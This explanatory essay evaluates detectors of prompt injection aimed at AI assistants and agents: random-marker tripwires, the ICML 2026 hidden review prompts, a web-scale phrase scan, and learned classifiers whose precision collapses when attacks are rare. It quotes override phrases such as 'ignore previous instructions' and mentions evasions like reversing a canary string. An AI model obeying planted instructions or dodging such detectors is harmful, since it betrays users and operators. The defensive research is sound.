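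With most tripwires, the defender has to guess how often something innocent will set them off, but if the tripwire is a randomly chosen marker, the defender can calculate the chance of a false alarm beforehand.

Suppose the service in the invented example puts a fake password of 16 random letters and digits among the data its AI assistant can read, then searches everything the assistant sends out for that string. There are 36^16 possible passwords, or about 8 × 10^24. If the assistant sends 10 million messages a month of 2,000 characters each, the string could begin in about 20 billion places, so the chance that it appears by accident in a given month is at most about one in 400 trillion. The search would catch an injection that makes the assistant send out the password, whatever language or wording the attacker used. It would miss the theft of anything else, and an attacker could evade it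 by telling the assistant to write the password backwards.

The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, planted markers to catch peer reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) is their own account. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submitted paper. In the PDF, they hid an instruction that a human reader would not see, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.

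The 170,000 phrases form about 14 billion pairs. If a reviewer who wrote every word personally happened to use ten of the phrases, those ten would make 45 pairs, and the chance that the paper's own pair was among them would be about one in 320 million.

The organisers found that 506 reviewers had broken the rule in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. They calculated a 0.0001 chance that the method would wrongly flag even one review by someone who had agreed not to use a language model.

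The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, who prove that the chance of an accident has an upper limit however people write. Take the simpler case of one marker per paper, drawn at random from a list of W phrases. If a human-written review contains k of the listed phrases, the chance that the drawn marker is one of them is k/W, because the reviewer wrote without knowing the draw. Adding these chances over all the reviews gives a limit for the whole conference:

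chance of any accidental hit ≤ listed phrases found across all human-written reviews / W

The organisers count each listed phrase at most once per review. They can do this before checking which marker belongs to which paper. If the limit is too high, they can drop the most common phrases or the reviews that contain the most listed phrases.

Rao and colleagues tested their markers on 28,028 reviews from another conference, ICLR 2024, where nobody had planted any. One kind of marker was an invented citation made of a random surname and year, with 109,989 possibilities. The reviews contained about 700 citations in that form, so the chance of even one accidental hit was at most about 0.6%. A list of 1,000 rare technical terms worked much worse because the average review contained 4.7 of them, which would produce about 130 accidental hits across the conference. A good marker therefore has to come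 from a long list of phrases that people seldom write.

Picking a phrase because it was rare in past reviews would not give the same guarantee. Rao and colleagues point out that its rarity is an average over many people, and a reviewer who likes the phrase would face repeated false accusations. A random draw avoids this because a reviewer's habits could match it only by luck.

The guarantee covers only accidental matches. A reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it in the review could also trigger a hit innocently, so the ICML organisers had a person inspect every hit. They did not publish how many hits the inspectors dismissed, so the precision of the search alone is unknown.

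Recall is weaker. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But a reviewer who knew about the marker could delete it, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues think they may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its output. Light rewriting might not have been enough to avoid detection. When Rao and colleagues had models from 2024 and early 2025 paraphrase marked reviews, the invented citation survived in at least 94% of them, but a marker made of a particular sequence of opening words never survived.

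Some researchers dislike the practice for other reasons. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), a critic named Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Atito may be right that hidden prompts won't fix peer review, but they could still be a good way to detect AI reviews.

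### 3,963 phrases and 1.2 billion addresses

The web search by Khodayari and colleagues shows what signature rules do on a very large scale. These are the counts behind the precisions given earlier, for Common Crawl alone:

| Unit counted | Examined | Matched | Hit rate | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single matches | | 27,860 | | 12,075 | 43% |
| Pages | 1.2 billion | 20,350 | 0.0017% | 9,676 | 48% |
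| Websites | 24.8 million | 999 | 0.0040% | 285 | 29% |

The three precisions differ because harmless matches are more likely than confirmed ones to share a page. Confirmed pages have about 1.25 confirmed matches each, while the other pages have up to 1.5 harmless ones, perhaps because a tutorial on prompt injection quotes several examples. Counting each page once therefore removes a larger share of the harmless matches, which raises precision from 43% to 48%.

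Counting each website once has the opposite effect and lowers precision to 29%, because it removes a larger share of the real matches than of the harmless ones. An operator who plants an instruction can easily put it on every page of a site. Confirmed websites have 34 confirmed pages each on average, while websites with only harmless matches have at most 15 matching pages each.

The lowest of these precisions may go with the cheapest review. At the invented price of 5 dollars per review, judging each of the 27,860 matches would cost 139,300 dollars, or about 490 dollars for each of the 285 confirmed websites. Judging each website once would cost about 5,000 dollars, or 18 dollars per confirmed website. Reviewing by website would still be far cheaper even if each website took five times as long to judge as a match.

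Judging a whole website by one match works only when all its matches have the same origin. The operator had planted the instructions on 179 of the 285 confirmed websites, and users had added them on 81, for example in comments. The other 25 were platforms that carry other people's material, such as job adverts, and had about 82 confirmed pages each. A reviewer who judges a whole job board by one advert will get many of the other adverts wrong.

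All three precisions also depend on the header matches, which the researchers accepted without inspecting them. If all 5,408 header matches on Common Crawl were harmless, precision by match would be 24% instead of 43%. That is very unlikely, because about 96% of the header matches across all the study's sources were in fields named X-AI or X-LLM, which belong to no web standard, so somebody must have added them on purpose. In a header, the phrase therefore works almost like a tripwire. Still, the researchers assumed this part of the precision rather than measuring it, although the headers reuse so few texts that checking a sample would have taken little work.

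The assumption matters even more in the study's two smaller sources, Censys and Shodan, search engines for devices and servers on the internet. The researchers confirmed 3,312 of 3,346 matches there, a precision of 99%, but about three quarters of those confirmed were header matches. They couldn't calculate a hit rate for these sources because they retrieved only matches.

The confirmed cases are also not all hostile, because they include the notices that try to protect data or expose bots. About 2,500 of them ask an AI system to reveal itself by including certain words in its answer, as ICML's hidden instructions did. A rule that treats every hidden instruction as an attack would have flagged every paper submitted to the conference.

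Of the 15,387 confirmed cases from all sources, the largest group (8,894) consists of attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for useless output, such as the word "cabbage" five million times. The study classes these as offensive, but some are probably protests by website owners who don't want AI companies to collect their pages. The most common text is a demand for random numbers, and the same demand appears at the start of a notice that the study classes as data protection. The more dangerous cases include 157 that contain commands such as deleting files or database tables.

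### Judging repeated hits in groups

When a fixed rule wrongly flags a harmless page, it flags every identical copy too, so a thousand copies produce a thousand false hits. A reviewer can judge these quickly by reading one copy and applying the same label to the rest.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the matches in stages. For each match, they recorded the phrase, 1,000 characters of surrounding text, where it appeared (header or body), and what contained it, such as a paragraph, a comment or a metadata field. They grouped matches that agreed on all four. After accepting the header matches, they read a random sample of 1,000 groups by hand to find recurring kinds of harmless match, mainly tutorials, code examples and documentation. They then gave the same label to other matches with similar surroundings, judging similarity by the HTML tags around the match, the parameters in the web address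 and the topic of the page.

The team sorted the remaining matches by website and topic and opened representative pages in a browser. They prioritized matches hidden from human readers, for instance with tiny or invisible text. Finally, they read the remaining unclear cases one at a time. Two reviewers split the work, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each. The study doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed.

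Grouping hits lowers the break-even precision, because one review covers several hits. Suppose the 196 harmless hits in the invented example come from 20 sources, such as a security newsletter that many customers receive, and the 4 attacks are all different. The reviewer then makes 24 judgements instead of 200, which costs 120 dollars instead of 1,000, or 60 cents per hit. If confirming an attack averts a loss of 10,000 dollars, the break-even precision falls from 0.05% to 0.006%.

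Labeling hits in groups saves work but adds a risk, because a wrong label affects the whole group. The most common text in the study accounts for 3,504 confirmed cases, so mislabeling it would change the total by 23%. An attack can also end up in a group that reviewers have already dismissed. This is unlikely when the members of a group share the same 1,000 characters. It's more likely when a label spreads by tags and topic, since an attacker could put a real instruction inside a code example on a programming page, where it would look like the harmless ones. A careful defender would probably use tags and topic to decide what to read first, and close hits unread only when the text is the same.

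### Wording that nobody foresaw

A signature rule finds only what its writer thought of. Khodayari and colleagues collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and published attacks, then varied the verbs, nouns and other parts to get 3,963 phrases. Such a list could easily miss a page that tells an AI system to "set aside whatever you were told earlier". The researchers say the search may also miss instructions in other languages, disguised or implied instructions, and text inside images. It cannot find instructions on pages behind a login, or on pages that show them only to AI systems.

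The study's lower bound of about 8 pages in a million could therefore be far below the true figure. If the phrases caught half of the pages with planted instructions, the true figure would be 16 in a million. If they caught one in a hundred, it would be 800. The scan can't show which is closer to the truth, because reviewers see only the pages that match a phrase.

The same limit affects the study's findings about the instructions it did detect. The researchers report that 99% of them try to override the AI system's current task and that 54 templates account for 95% of cases, and they conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting those templates. But the search looked largely for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so it was bound to find mostly overrides, and mostly in familiar wording. Rules built from the 54 templates would catch nearly everything this search caught,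 but that is no evidence of how well they would catch instructions the search missed. The researchers acknowledge that their findings describe only the instructions they observed.

The people who wrote these instructions don't seem to be trying hard to avoid detection. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for year-old copies of the confirmed Common Crawl pages, and 66% of the 8,620 copies they found already matched the phrases. Someone who wants to get past a filter can often test new wording against it in private until something works. An old list of phrases may therefore keep catching careless authors for years while its recall against determined attackers falls.

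Defenders who use tripwires also need foresight, but they have to predict what an attacker will want from their systems rather than how the attacker will phrase an instruction. The service's fake password can catch an attempt to steal a password however the instruction is worded, but it won't be triggered if the instruction tells the assistant to forward a customer's invoices.

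## Learned detectors and how their error rates change in use

A learned detector can catch wording that nobody foresaw, because its makers don't write its conditions by hand. They collect examples of attacks and harmless text, and a program finds the features that distinguish the two.

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, built one of the simplest kinds of learned detector. It cuts a text into overlapping fragments of three to five characters and looks each one up in a list of up to 15,000. Each listed fragment has a weight, positive if it points towards an attack and negative if it points towards harmless text. The detector adds up the weights to get a score, and a text that scores above zero is a hit. Large neural networks calculate their scores in far more complicated ways, but they also finish by comparing the score with a threshold.

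### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Lowering a learned detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items, so its recall and false-positive rate both depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for all thresholds. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item.

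Suppose a detector scores three attacks at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless documents at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair an attack with a harmless document, and the attack scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two attacks and one harmless document, so its precision is 67%.

If a thousand copies of each harmless document arrive, the attack still scores higher in 11 of every 12 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But the detector now flags 1,000 harmless documents along with the two attacks, and precision falls to 0.2%. The AUROC doesn't change with the base rate because each pair contains one attack and one harmless document.

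The AUROC also covers the whole curve, including false-positive rates too high for any defender to handle. A detector that misses every attack until its false-positive rate reaches 4 in 100,000, and catches every attack beyond that point, has an AUROC of 0.99996. Yet it is useless to a service that can't review more false hits than that.

### More recall, at a price

Corll compared the small classifier with 75 hand-written patterns covering ten kinds of attack. The test set had 524 texts, and 248 (47%) were attacks. The patterns had a reported precision of 99.2% but a recall of 14.1%. The classifier, trained on 5,000 carefully chosen examples, had a recall of 96% and a precision of 88.5%, with 31 false hits among the 276 harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2, a small language model that Meta trained to detect such attacks, had a recall of 44% and 14 false hits.

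This gain in recall is the main argument for learned detectors. The classifier also needs less than a millisecond per text, so running it costs almost nothing. But nearly half the texts in the test were attacks. If the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall like this as attacks became rarer:

| Share of texts that are attacks | 75 patterns | Small classifier | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
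| 47% (the test set) | 99.2% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| 1% | 58% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.85% | 0.87% |
| One in a million | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 114,000 |

In the invented example of 10 million documents a month, the classifier would flag about 1.1 million harmless ones. Reviewing them would cost $5.6 million, or about $585,000 per attack found.

The figures in the patterns' column are doubtful because they don't fit the test set. A recall of 14.1% means the patterns caught 35 of the 248 attacks. With 35 correct hits, precision would be 100% with no false hits and 97.2% with one, so it can't be the reported 99.2%. Corll may have calculated that precision on other data.

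If a test of n harmless items produces no false hits, the true false-positive rate is, as a rule of thumb, below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 276 harmless texts the limit is 1.1%, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence of a very low rate. If the patterns' true rate were 1.1%, their precision on rare attacks would be only about one and a half times the classifier's, instead of 16 times.

Test sets in this field usually contain a large share of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audits eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. Between 16% and 86% of the test samples were attacks or other anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share to measure its effect on precision, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source.

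The researchers then ran the missing tests on their own detectors. Each detector uses the record of a finished session to estimate whether planted text hijacked the agent. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. One detector combines counts of the tools used with ten other features, such as session length.

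That detector has an AUROC of 0.879. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. Half the test sessions were attacks, so its precision was 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, precision would be 0.4%.

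A neural network that reads the order of the tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936, only slightly higher. But it flagged just 4.5% of harmless sessions, and if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 24%, three times as high. However, its recall was lower, at 68%.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

These calculations also don't account for the mix of harmless items. The tool-counting detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harder ones that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, with the same threshold and recall, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard. It also flagged 22% of sessions in which an attack had failed. A defender who counts attempts as attacks would call those flags correct.

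Detectors that read text often mistake harmless discussions of security for attacks. Corll's classifier flagged 11% of the harmless texts in the main test, but 52% of a set of harmless security documents, such as white papers that quote attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21% of those security documents.

*PIDS-Bench* has a main test of 3,918 prompts, 53% of them attacks. The best detector trained on its data, a language model called DeBERTa, reached an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.) But the detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that touch on security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. It flagged 48% of 600 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

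A simpler detector in the benchmark shows how such errors arise. It learned large weights for words like "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". It assigned a 72% probability of attack to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool.

Fixed rules have this weakness too. The benchmark's keyword rules flagged no ordinary harmless prompts in the main test, but they flagged 23% of the 1,472 harmless security-related prompts. They also caught only 3.5% of attacks, far fewer than a learned detector.

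A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. The researchers tested three kinds of detector at thresholds from 0 to 1, in small steps. At thresholds that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above, DeBERTa flagged at least 23% of the 872 prompts on average. In one training run, 32% of all the security-related prompts scored 0.9 or more, so a threshold high enough to exclude them would also miss many attacks.

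Extra training helped only on prompts similar to the new examples. After the researchers added 419 harmless examples resembling the prompts they had written themselves, DeBERTa flagged 0.1% of their own prompts instead of 48%. On prompts from public collections, the rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. A team that tested the retrained detector only on its own prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

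These sets deliberately concentrate difficult text, so a detector should flag less than 31% of a whole stream of documents. But when attacks are rare, even a little difficult text can produce many false hits for each real one. Suppose one document in a thousand in the invented example discusses security, and the detector flags 31% of those. Those documents alone would produce 3,100 false hits a month, which would cost 15,500 dollars to review.

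Other subjects can change error rates just as much. One of the benchmark's detectors flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts but 25% of 250 harmless legal ones. If 1% of the invented service's documents were legal texts of that kind, they would produce about 25,000 false hits a month, more than twice the 10,000 assumed for the learned detector across all the service's documents. Recall also varies with subject, and another detector caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 44% of those phrased in the language of computer code.

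### Thresholds on unfamiliar material

A threshold is a point on one detector's scoring scale and may mean nothing on another's. *PIDS-Bench* reports training DeBERTa five times on the same data, changing only the random starting conditions. The five versions performed almost equally well, but their best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A service that retrains its detector and keeps the old threshold could therefore send reviewers far more hits than before, or almost none.

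A detector's false alarm rate can also rise without retraining, when the detector meets material that was not in its training data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* simulated an agent starting to use new tools by hiding the names of more and more tools and leaving everything else about the sessions unchanged. With all the names hidden, the share of harmless sessions flagged rose from 19% to 66% for the tool-counting detector and from 4.5% to 74% for the neural network. Once half the tool calls involved unknown tools, the neural network had lost its advantage in AUROC.

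This happened mostly because the neural network had a special input for unknown tools but never learned to use it, as no training session contained an unknown tool. Randomly hiding some tool names during training fixed most of the problem. The retrained network flagged between 5% and 7% of harmless sessions, however many names were hidden.

But thresholds also failed for a detector without any such gap. This detector uses a language model to convert the full text of each step into numbers, so it handles a new tool name like any other text. The researchers trained it on four of the five fields and tested it on the fifth. It still ranked sessions well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, but its threshold was wrong for every held-out field. It had flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions on familiar fields, but flagged 4.6% in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% in web browsing. In banking and email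 it missed more attacks, and recall fell to 35% and 62%.

A defender can adjust the threshold without knowing which items are attacks, by choosing one that produces only as many hits as reviewers can handle. This controls the review load but doesn't help a detector that ranks items poorly. When the researchers set thresholds this way, using 200 unlabelled sessions from each new field, the tool-counting detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions. The neural network's recall dropped to between 12% and 27% at a 2% attack rate.

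Resetting the threshold can make a failing detector useful again if it still ranks attacks above most harmless traffic. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a simple text classifier on some applications and used it on others. With the threshold from the old applications, it caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 87% when the threshold was set on the new application's own harmless traffic.

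### Learning the test instead of the attack

A learned detector learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless examples in its training data, even something unrelated to attacking. The easiest way to expose this is to test the detector on data that someone else made.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded sessions of real models in simulated applications. All of them did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The tool-counting detector flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo and tested on other tasks there. AgentDojo sessions therefore do contain signs of an attack that these detectors can learn, but the ones trained on AgentDrift had learned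 something else.

The best AgentDrift detector was a simple text classifier with an AUROC of 0.999 and no false hits on 825 harmless sessions. Its strongest sign that a session was harmless was the number "2026", which appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions and under 5% of hijacked ones. This difference is an accident of how the benchmark's makers generated the data. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, the classifier flagged nothing.

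Detectors can also take a shortcut on AgentDojo, because five fixed strings appear in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that looks for these strings has an AUROC of 0.998, slightly better than the best learned detector. The strings also appear in 95% of the sessions where the attack failed, so the rule detects the benchmark's attack text rather than a hijacked agent. Learned detectors are meant to catch attacks that are worded differently, and a high score on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a detector would do so.

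Kale and Vishwanath found shortcuts that don't involve the text. They studied probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a conversation. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. The usual test measures how well a probe distinguishes the moment just after an agent has read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations.

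An ordinary classifier reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 using only seven numbers per moment and none of the text itself. Four of the numbers described the moment's position in the conversation, and three described the lengths of the texts. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so a probe can pass the test by detecting its position in the conversation.

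To see how much the probes relied on this, Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models. They compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also tried harmless notices in the attack's format, and harmless instructions for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they trained a new probe with examples of the first two kinds added to its harmless training data, along with attacks stripped of their usual format. The table gives the median share flagged at the default threshold, in applications that the probes had seen in training:

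| What the agent has just read | Usual probe | New classifier, usual data | New classifier, added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text without the injection | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction for a person | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| The attack without its usual format | 98% | 97% | 96% |

The added examples accounted for most of the improvement and barely reduced recall. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe caught only 58% of the attacks that lacked their usual format, while the usual probe caught 95%. AgentDojo also reuses attacker accounts, so some of the detections in familiar applications may come from recognising an account number.

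Corll reached a similar remedy in a different way. Classifiers trained on loosely assembled public data had learned to associate words such as "secret" and "password" with attacks, although many harmless texts contain them. Corll therefore matched attacks with harmless examples of similar language, format, topic and length. While checking the data, Corll also found an 18.6% overlap between the training and test data in one earlier comparison. Without that check, the classifier's score would have included test examples it had already seen in training.

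A strict threshold hides many of these faults. At the default threshold, Kale and Vishwanath's usual probe flagged 315,000 of every million texts that an agent read, assuming 1% contained attacks. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless texts, it flagged about 20,000 and still caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Their new probe caught 95% with about the same number of hits. But when they set the new probe's threshold to meet that 1% target on half of an application's tasks and tested it on the other half, it flagged between 0% and 16% of harmless texts, depending on the model.

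### Better models

Most of the detectors so far are small. One could argue that false alarms will disappear as models improve, because a large modern model can distinguish an attack from an article about attacks.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. It describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to plant instructions in a simulated assistant's mail. During the contest, the organisers used an earlier test set and 300 synthetic emails to set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless items. In the invented example, a 5% rate would produce 500,000 false hits a month.

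At stricter settings chosen afterwards, the detectors flagged none of the harmless synthetic emails. They were then tested on 25,323 attacks from the first round that had made the assistant send an email. The updated version of a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production caught 68% of these attacks. A probe called TaskTracker caught 76% to 95%, depending on which language model it read, and a large language model prompted to act as a judge caught 99.4%. The judge therefore had far higher recall than the text classifier, with no false hits from either on the small sample of harmless emails. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its recall, so a figure from past attacks may not hold for later ones.

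*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* gives a more mixed picture. It tests AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Nobody trained it on either benchmark, and it ranked AgentDojo sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.93. The researchers ran it with Llama 3.3 70B and with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5:

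| Share of sessions flagged | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions, AgentDojo | 90% | 88% |
| 392 harmless sessions, AgentDojo | 17% | 3.8% |
| Hijacked sessions, AgentDrift | 85% | 87% |
| 825 harmless sessions, AgentDrift | 22% | 31% |

The newer model cut false alarms by more than three quarters on AgentDojo but raised them by two fifths on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on one benchmark and 5.4% on the other.

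This comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer model, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting and with a prompt that left out what the agent had read. Its refusals also counted as hits, and without them the 3.8% falls to 2.8%. But Meta had tested the prompt on AgentDojo, which may make both models look better there.

Better models will probably produce fewer false alarms, and the rarity of attacks doesn't rule out a very low false-alarm rate. But a defender can't assume that an improvement on one kind of material will carry over to another. Large models also take around a second per item, as Kale and Vishwanath note. At that speed, processing 10 million documents a month requires about four copies running continuously, unless a faster detector first reduces the number of documents.

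### How low the false-positive rate must be

To match the rules' cost of 250 dollars per attack found, the learned detector in the invented example can produce at most 400 hits a month, 392 of them false. That is a false-positive rate of about one in 25,000 harmless documents.

Some of the detectors above had no false hits at all in a test, but the samples were small:

| Harmless items tested | False hits | Highest true rate the result allows (95% confidence) | False hits a month at that rate |
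|---|---|---|---|
| 825 synthetic agent sessions | 0 | 0.4% | 40,000 |
| 300 synthetic emails | 0 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 250 medical texts | 0 | 1.2% | 120,000 |
| 1,848 ordinary prompts | about 23 | 1.8% | 180,000 |

The lowest limit is for agent sessions, and it comes from the classifier that relied on "2026". The emails come from Abdelnabi and colleagues, assuming they used the same 300 emails for the stricter settings. The medical texts and ordinary prompts come from *PIDS-Bench*.

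None of these tests could show a false-hit rate as low as 4 in 100,000, even if the detector achieved it. By the rule of thumb, that would take about 75,000 harmless items with no false hits. The tests can't even confirm the 0.1% that the invented example assumes for its learned detector. The evidence for fixed phrases is much better. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages and wrongly flagged only about 9 in a million.

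A service can get better evidence from its own documents. It can run the learned detector for a month and count the hits without reviewing them, or it can sort the documents by score and review only the top 400. With the second method, almost any learned detector can reach the required false-positive rate, as long as too many documents don't have the same score. It is still unclear how many of the 10 attacks would be among those 400.

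The published recall figures don't show how many attacks a learned detector would catch here, because they were measured at much looser thresholds. DeBERTa caught 98% of the attacks in *PIDS-Bench* while flagging 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, a rate 250 times too high for this service. At a stricter threshold, attacks would have to score higher than harmless documents that look like attacks. If one document in a thousand discusses security, and 32% of those score 0.9 or more, about 3,200 harmless documents would score that high, but the review list has only 400 places. If only 4 of the 10 attacks made the list, finding each one would cost 500 dollars, twice as much as with the rules.

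## Estimating how many attacks a detector misses

In the invented example, 10 documents a month contain an attack. A real service would know only about the attacks its reviewers had confirmed, which with the fixed rules would be 4 among 200 hits. The rules' recall would be 40% if there were 10 attacks that month and 4% if there were 100, but the 200 hits could look the same in both cases. Reading the hits more carefully doesn't help, because every missed attack is among the 9,999,800 documents that the rules didn't flag.

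A service that has reviewed every hit from two detectors can compare how many attacks each found, say 8 and 4, without knowing the recall of either. It needs recall to decide whether to look for a better detector. If 2 attacks a month escape both detectors and each costs $10,000, a third detector can save at most $20,000 a month, but if 200 escape, it could save up to $2 million.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign that the attacks missed by two production prompt-injection detectors were mostly weak. The missed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks the detectors caught.

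### Reading unflagged documents at random

The most direct way to find missed attacks is to pay someone to read documents the detector didn't flag. In the invented example, the rules miss 6 attacks, so a reviewer should expect to read half of the unflagged documents to find 3 of them. That is about 5 million documents and would cost 25 million dollars.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general relation for a random sample of all items:

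items to read = recall × (1 − recall) / (base rate × standard error²)

To measure a recall of 40% with a standard error of 10 percentage points, a reviewer needs a sample containing about 24 attacks. If one document in a million is an attack, the reviewer would have to read about 24 million documents, which would cost 120 million dollars. The service receives only 10 million documents a month.

A more affordable sample will almost certainly contain no attacks at all. The rule of three gives the highest rate of missed attacks that such a result still allows. Suppose a share p of the unflagged documents are attacks. A randomly chosen document is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent choices are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

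(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 3 is also the number of attacks a reviewer would expect to see at that rate.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) presented the rule to doctors, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only a risk above 3%. Applied to the invented service, the rule gives these limits:

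| Unflagged documents read, no attack found | Cost | Most attacks the rules could be missing per month | Lowest possible recall of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 12,000 dollars | 12,500 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 500,000 dollars | 300 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 5 million dollars | 30 | 12% |
| 5 million | 25 million dollars | 6 | 40% |

The last row is slightly too cautious, because the rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole.

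The sample size of 2,399 comes from lawyers, who face the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a lawsuit. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of that size estimates the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones to within 2 percentage points, and the field became oddly fixated on the number. With 10 million unreviewed documents, that margin is 200,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that such samples give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

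Random checks work much better when problems are common. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a single rater inspected 120 files that a security scanner had not flagged and judged that 2 contained a real problem. The study reports this as a miss rate of 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 5.9%). But 1.7% is the share of unflagged files that contain a problem, not the share of problems that the scanner missed. In the invented example, the rules miss 60% of attacks, yet only 0.00006% of the unflagged documents contain one.

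Using the upper bound as an estimate is also a mistake. After 100,000 clean checks, the service could say that the rules miss up to 300 attacks a month, multiply by 10,000 dollars per attack, and conclude that it is losing 3 million dollars a month. That would justify buying almost any detector. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire in this way. They recommend including whatever else is known in the calculation and carrying the full uncertainty through to the decision.

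### Reading more where the score is high

A service with a learned detector can use the detector's scores to choose which documents people read. Reviewers read a larger share of the high-scoring documents, and the service corrects for this by counting each attack they find as one divided by the document's chance of being selected. For example, if reviewers read one in five documents from a group, each attack they find there counts as five.

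In the invented example, about 10,000 of the documents that the rules pass score above the learned detector's threshold, and they contain 4 of the 6 missed attacks. Suppose reviewers read one in five of these and one in 5,000 of the rest. That makes about 2,000 documents from each group, for 20,000 dollars in total. The average estimate is

4 × (1/5) × 5 + 2 × (1/5,000) × 5,000 = 6

which is exactly right. But reviewers would come across one of the two low-scoring attacks only about once in 2,500 months, and the estimate for that month would jump by 5,000. In every other month the estimate averages 4. A service that used this method for ten years would almost certainly conclude that the rules miss 4 attacks a month.

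The method therefore depends on two assumptions. Every document must have some chance of being selected, or the estimate will be wrong even on average. Most attacks must also score fairly high, or the estimate will almost always be too low.

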